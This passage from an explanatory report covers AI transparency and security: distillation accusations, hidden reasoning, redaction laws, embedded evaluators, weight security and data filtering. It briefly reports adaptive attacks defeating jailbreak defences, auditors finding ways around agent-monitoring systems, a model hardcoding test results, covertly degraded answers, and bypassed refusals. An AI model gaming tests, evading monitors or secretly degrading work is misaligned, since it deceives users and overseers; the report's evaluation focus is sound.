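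The most exposed systems explain a decision by showing the training examples that influenced it most, so each explanation reveals part of the training data. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire dataset in some cases by choosing their queries well. Members of minorities were at high risk of exposure because unusual records influence a model more.

Later papers describe more leaks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that a simple model published to explain a complicated one can reveal more about who was in the training data than the complicated model does. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites attacks that infer a person's race or gender from an explanation, and others that reconstruct private inputs from explanations offered on leading commercial platforms. Differential privacy can also reduce these risks.

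How much explanations reveal about a model depends on who receives them and how many they can request. A refused loan applicant who gets one letter listing the main reasons learns little about the model, while a public interface that returns exact gradients for any input reveals far more. But the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and checking would require the kind of access that the lender has reason to refuse.

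### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can reproduce a language model's abilities without recovering its weights by training another model on the original's outputs, a technique called distillation. Plain text outputs are enough, and the new model behaves like the original on the tasks they cover. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, so the technique is not suspect in itself.

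Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that they held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each banned account with a new one. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting answers when a new version of Claude came out, and redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

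Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, the infrastructure they used and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity. The evidence described is specific enough to take seriously, but the post does not include the underlying records. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the account of a company that competes with the accused and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

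The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the accused companies gained from them. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it doesn't measure how much. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the accusations for Fortune, placed them in a long debate over the line between fraud and ordinary industry practice. Opening accounts under false pretences breaks the terms of service whatever the accounts are for, but whether training on the models' answers amounts to theft is a separate question.

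The White House made its own accusation on July 22, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes a post by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones.

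Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day. The Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before, crediting the country's progress to its own research and investment and to international cooperation. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launched so close together. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some highlighted K3's own technical innovations.

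The timing is a good argument against the claim that K3 is largely a copy of Fable. It is a weaker argument against Fable having a smaller role, since a developer can add distilled examples in the last stage of training. Watermarks would be stronger evidence if Bessent meant a statistical mark that the American companies had deliberately put into their text. If he meant turns of phrase typical of American chatbots, a model could have picked those up from the large amount of chatbot text on the open web. Even K3's published weights could not settle the question, because they do not record where the training examples came from. The best evidence would be in the American companies' logs.

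### Hidden reasoning and suspicious customers

Distillation gives developers a reason to hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning shows each step towards it and is much more useful for training another model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If a developer displays the full reasoning, competitors can collect it directly. The developer may also not want users to read dangerous details that appear in the reasoning before the model refuses a request. It can avoid both problems by showing only a short summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

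When a model's reasoning is hidden, a user who gets a wrong answer can't find the step where it went wrong, and a summary may leave that step out. Auditors also lose clues to behaviour that looks fine from outside. For example, if a model passes a programming test by writing the expected results into its code, its reasoning might show that it planned to. This would be a lead rather than proof, as with any account a model gives of its own answers. Still, hiding the reasoning hurts an honest auditor more than a determined copier, because reasoning that a model makes up afterwards can be good training material even if it differs from the original, but it is poor evidence of what the model did.

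Developers also look for distillers among their customers. Anthropic describes the signs as very large numbers of requests that focus on a few abilities and repeat the same structure. Outside examiners send similar requests. Testing a closed model's memory of *The Great Gatsby* from its text output alone would take about 27 million requests, more than the three Chinese companies are accused of sending in total.

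Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says are the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine researchers also use these routes. The company is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers. Researchers studying those answers could not easily tell whether such a change had affected their results.

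## Telling auditors more than the public

A developer can tell some people more than others. It can publish a summary of its safety tests, send the full results to a regulator and let a few examiners work with the model itself. The public then relies on people who have seen evidence they are not allowed to share.

### What developers tell the public

Developers of leading closed models usually publish a system card with each major release, describing the model, the tests of its dangerous abilities and its safeguards. In one card, Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. According to the Future of Life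 Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have published a trial like this by July 2025.

A developer can publish the result of such a trial without helping anyone build a weapon. It has good reason to withhold the plans and the rubric, since a list of what a good plan must contain is a partial guide to writing one. Other omissions protect the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Readers of a system card often cannot tell whether a developer left something out for security or commercial reasons.

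*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

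The scores fell partly because the index became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed many of the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which landed in the middle or bottom group. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI.

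The index found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from memorized answers. Companies that published weights were not necessarily open about other things. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect effort. The index also records what companies disclose without testing whether it is true.

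Some developers also publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change to the prompt made its chatbot Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication lets outsiders object to an instruction, but they cannot confirm that the service uses the prompt they have read.

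### Does a safeguard need to be secret?

Knowing how a safeguard works helps people defeat it. In the 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, adapting their methods to each one. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested against attackers who did not adapt.

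Inside knowledge also helps auditors find vulnerabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which it looked for ways around the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In the first, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. In the second, later that year, METR worked with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research and found more at OpenAI.

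These results support testing safeguards in the open more than they support hiding them. An attacker can learn a lot about a hidden filter by sending it requests and noting which ones it blocks, so a defence that fails in tests once attackers adapt will probably fail in use too. Secrecy does delay attackers, and it is most valuable for details they could use at once, such as an unrepaired gap or the exact score at which a filter blocks a request. A developer can withhold those details and still publish what kind of safeguard it uses, who attacked it and how often they succeeded.

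Hiding the existence of a safeguard also harms honest users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to send questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. For people using Fable to develop frontier AI, it planned to worsen the answers in ways they could not see. Anthropic reversed the second policy within days, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A researcher who got a poor answer under that policy could not have known whether Fable had made a mistake or the safeguard had interfered. An open refusal would have withheld the same help without spoiling anyone's results, although a competitor would then have known to try another route.

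### What the law lets developers black out

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the results, and discloses whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

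Developers may redact these documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and explain why, and keep the full version for five years, according to another law firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The statute requires this explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

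State officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office or the attorney general may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security (Goodwin, 2025). The Act exempts the reports from California's public-records law, so members of the public cannot obtain them through a records request (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

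However, no official automatically receives the unredacted framework or model report. The attorney general would need a reason to investigate before catching an improper redaction, such as a tip from an employee, whom the Act protects against retaliation. The attorney general could then compare the two versions and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer does not break the rule against misleading public statements if it honestly and reasonably believed what it said. The five-year record makes improper redaction risky for a company that already expects an investigation, but it does little to prompt one.

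New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a stronger check on redactions. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 let large developers redact their published safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of staff and customers. But the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's, with a published framework and similar grounds for redaction. They also created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which, as a specialised body, may question a redaction sooner than a prosecutor who waits for complaints. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

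European Union rules give the regulator more information than the public. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, with exemptions for some open-source models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail for the most capable models. A company that signs the code gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each such model, unredacted unless national security law forbids it. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company may remove anything from those summaries that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

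An EU official can therefore compare the public version with the full one without first suspecting a violation. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand the access needed. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers will uncover few problems unless the AI Office has enough skilled people to read what it receives. The code also calls for private evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what that means in practice.

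Private evaluators have begun to check redactions by agreement with developers. In March 2026 METR (2026) read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions on four criteria. For a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). California's law does not ensure that anyone compares the public and unredacted versions, and private evaluators can do so only when the developer invites them.

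### Ways to let an examiner in

No one can run a new test using only public documents, redacted or not, so in 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed research interfaces. A developer would keep the weights on its own servers but let approved researchers do more than the public can, such as see the logits, fine-tune the model, study its internal activity and return to a version that stays unchanged. The developer could record every request and close the account of anyone who seemed to be trying to copy the model. But each added function may reveal more than the developer intended. Options in OpenAI's interface, for example, turned out to expose a model's last layer.

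Developers can give outsiders access to usage data in a similar way. Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, through the same privacy-preserving tool that its own teams use. The institutions could ask their own questions instead of waiting for Anthropic to publish an analysis, but they relied on the tool to summarise the data correctly.

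An examiner can also work on the developer's premises or use its computers remotely. Either way, the examiner can read code and internal documents and ask the staff to explain them. This is the best arrangement for an open-ended investigation, because the examiner can choose each question based on earlier answers. It is also the hardest to keep confidential, because examiners will remember what they saw.

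Secure hardware suits narrower jobs. Suppose a government wants to test a company's model on questions about biological weapons, but the government will not reveal the questions and the company will not reveal the weights. Both encrypt their files and send them to a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected chip that can also attest to a training run. Before releasing its keys, each side checks a signed hash of the program to confirm that it is the one they agreed on. The chip decrypts the files internally, runs the questions through the model and releases only the score.

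The two sides still have to agree on what the program may release, because a program that printed every internal number could leak the weights. The government also needs a hash of the weights that customers are using, or the company could submit a safer model for the test. Both sides must also trust the chip maker, a requirement that Zingg and colleagues note for attested training.

Government testers have advantages over private evaluators. They can use classified knowledge about weapons and do not depend on the developer for business. They can also get models with the system-level safeguards switched off, as the American and British institutes did for their comparison with Kimi K3. But they can still have little time for testing, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

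### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for months with access close to an employee's. The idea grew out of smaller exercises. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning, which the companies hide from customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no redaction had removed information important to its conclusions.

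On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the contract talks who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

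Ten days later Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

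Excluding model design leaves a gap, because an evaluator may need to know how a model works to judge whether a monitoring method will catch the model's mistakes. Anthropic excludes it because METR also works with other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing.

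Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started there by reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. A trial period makes some sense when a company does not yet know an evaluator, but a report that needed Anthropic's approval is not independent evidence in the same way as METR's.

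OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Scope and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
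| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo and OpenAI negotiated detailed terms on evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's account of a problem that left no written record may therefore have very little effect on the published report.

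Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects and considers the evaluators well chosen, but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain people, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and ties them to the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. The accord is worded more loosely than Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, Mowshowitz is right. Short studies of questions agreed in advance can be rigorous, but they may miss problems outside the contract that an employee could notice.

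OpenAI employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. The company said it dismissed three employees in October for violating policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way other employees may become more cautious, and evaluators learn little from interviewing people who are afraid to answer.

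### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic illustrates what confidential access can and cannot give the public. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This arrangement predated the embedded evaluators and was separate from them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI help accounted for much of the increase.

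METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative for these conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff did not all agree, but outside experts cannot examine it to form their own view.

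In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about what makes AI research faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so keeping the details secret helped its business as well as safety.

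Even so, access to the private documents changed what the public learned. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version that METR reviewed was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts from METR's review that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

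The published claim was not false, but a reader was unlikely to guess from it how close the estimate was to the line. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out this difference, which mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

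### Who chooses the examiner, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, even if its staff are honest.

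METR comes much closer to passing. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But it still needs their permission for future access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften its next one, even if nobody asks it to.

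There is some evidence that evaluators can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but it is only one company, and politicians and the press were watching closely at the time. Nobody yet knows what would happen to an evaluator whose findings would stop a major release.

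Six people also cannot read everything a large company produces. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside big banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave important things unread. Bank examiners also have the backing of a regulator that can compel the bank to answer, which METR lacks.

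The tests are immature, so more people would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from the results about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. An embedded evaluator can see how a model has behaved in the company's daily work, and so relies less on artificial tests.

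Congress may eventually require some audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Until a law like this passes, an American developer can decline an evaluator's terms.

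### Guarding the files

All these arrangements depend on the developer keeping its weights secure. A developer that withholds its weights but guards them badly risks the harms of open release without the benefits. A thief can do everything with the weights that someone who downloads an open-weight model can, but has no reason to share them with honest examiners.

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which catalogues 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop:

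| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND recommended that developers gather all copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people who can read them and harden the programs that use them. It judged that a company could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

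Limiting how fast data can leave a system helps protect model weights because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, fills a terabyte. At one megabyte a second, copying it out would take more than 11 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Text answers are small enough that they can still get through, but a service with millions of users needs a faster connection, so the limit protects it less.

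Outsiders can place developers on RAND's scale only roughly. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state operations. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year used RAND's scale to set goals, from roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help with weapons to level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but these goals don't prove that the protections are in place. California now requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they may redact the description for cybersecurity reasons, and a detailed account of the defences would help a thief.

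Each person or system with access gives a thief another place to try. Suppose that every access point has the same small chance p of being broken into within a year, and that the break-ins are independent. With n access points, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, ten access points give a chance of about 10%, and fifty give about 39%. Real access points are not equally risky, and one careless supplier may be riskier than twenty careful employees. But the formula still explains why RAND wants few copies and few readers.

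Evaluators are among these added points, and attackers have already targeted them. In March 2026 somebody stole a METR key for public models and used it to run up a large amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

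METR also limits what its own people know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the damage one careless or dishonest employee can do, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to check an evaluator's reasoning before publication.

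How evaluators get access affects the risk more than how many evaluators there are. An evaluator that receives a copy of the weights has to protect it as well as the developer does, which few non-profits could afford. Six people using Anthropic's hardware inside Anthropic's systems add six possible insider threats but no second copy of the weights, and Anthropic can monitor their accounts as it does its employees' accounts. The drawback is that Anthropic can see what its evaluators are examining.

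## Making weights less dangerous to publish

Retraining removes a model's refusals so easily that a developer who publishes weights cannot rely on them. Some researchers and developers have tried to publish models that lack a dangerous ability. A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen cannot explain how to do it, even after its refusals are removed. Others change the form of the weights so that people can run the model but cannot easily alter or copy it.

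No known method is permanent, because anyone with the weights can teach the model what its developer left out. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. At best, a developer can make harmful retraining too much trouble. Methods should therefore be compared by how much text, skill and computing power an attacker needs to defeat them.

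### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

The main argument for filtering data before training is that a language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the documents their filter flagged.

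The filter first searches every document for words from a list of specialist terms, and documents with almost none of them go straight into the training data. A small language model then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Because this slower stage covers only part of the collection, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But it also removed many harmless documents, as Casper and colleagues point out in their review (O'Brien is an author of both papers).

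Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the hazardous subject without lowering their scores on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this text, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. By comparison, 51 examples were enough to remove the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 models, because those models already contained the knowledge that an attacker would have to add to a filtered model.

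For an attacker, finding the text is harder than getting the computing power, at least with a model of this size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so this retraining takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip could do in less than a day. The 300 million tokens of text would fill more than 2,000 long books at typical word lengths. However, only one group has to do this, since it can share the retrained model. The experiment also doesn't show how well the protection would hold against more retraining than the researchers tried.

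Filtering training data gives weaker protection against someone who can supply the missing facts. It removes a model's knowledge of a subject but not its general ability to read a text and reason about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker still needs the right documents, and an amateur may not know which ones to trust. But anyone who runs a model on their own machine can connect it to a search tool, with no host to block the results. The researchers concluded that filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards.

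Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. It has been less effective at changing general tendencies, such as toxicity, or removing knowledge of narrow scientific topics. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective. The differences are hard to explain because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. Narrow topics may be hard to remove partly because models can piece together knowledge from hints scattered across documents that look harmless individually.

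A filter with a small error rate can still miss many dangerous documents in a large collection. If 100,000 documents explain something dangerous and the filter catches 99% of them, the model still trains on 1,000. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. A filter also has to work in every language in the collection, and whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. The developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and may then have to start again.

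### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model, this time to address the danger of hacking. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and has 2.8 trillion weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched it on October 23 through its own apps and interface. Moonshot published the weights on November 4 under a licence that lets people modify and retrain the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

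Moonshot saw the model become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter commentary on the company's launch post, says that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data for the middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks in the later reinforcement learning stage. The company removed security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

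Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on, within three attempts. Constantin and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article from a Chinese technology site, give these scores:

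| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved about four in five tasks. Moonshot has not published the test and no outsider has verified the results, so the only evidence for even this modest effect is the company's own report.

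According to The Indian Express, Moonshot said when it announced the model that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It never claimed to have made the model harmless. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model in the table without the cuts, and with them it came second to DeepSeek's. Moonshot also says that closed models already public for at least three months remained ahead.

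Scores on another hacking test, ExploitBench, fit that claim. IT之家 lists 74.7 for K3.1 Pro, 83.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Maier cautions that Moonshot compiled its comparisons from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs, so the conditions differed. The gap may also be small on some benchmarks. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, puts the filtered model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one of them.

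There are two likely reasons why the filter achieved so little. The first is that Moonshot started from K3, which could already hack, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before their models had learned anything. British and American government institutes tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. NIST reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 finished the whole attack at least once, although the network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

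The second reason is that hacking overlaps with programming much more than making a pathogen overlaps with ordinary biology. Someone who understands how a program manages its memory already knows most of what they need to understand how an attacker could corrupt it. A model trained on huge amounts of code can therefore learn much of what it needs for hacking without reading about attacks. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

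Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, so it does not show how quickly someone could add the missing skills by retraining the model. The model's size would deter many people from trying. IT之家 calculates that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far too much for a consumer graphics card. But a state or a large criminal group could rent suitable machines.

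K3.1 Pro's refusals are a separate safeguard from the filter. In November, a test by the research organisation FAR.AI found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the testers had bypassed its safeguards (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). This doesn't show whether the filter worked, because a model can agree to help with an attack and still be bad at it. It does mean that people who want to misuse the model can use whatever hacking ability the filter left behind.

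### Removing knowledge after training

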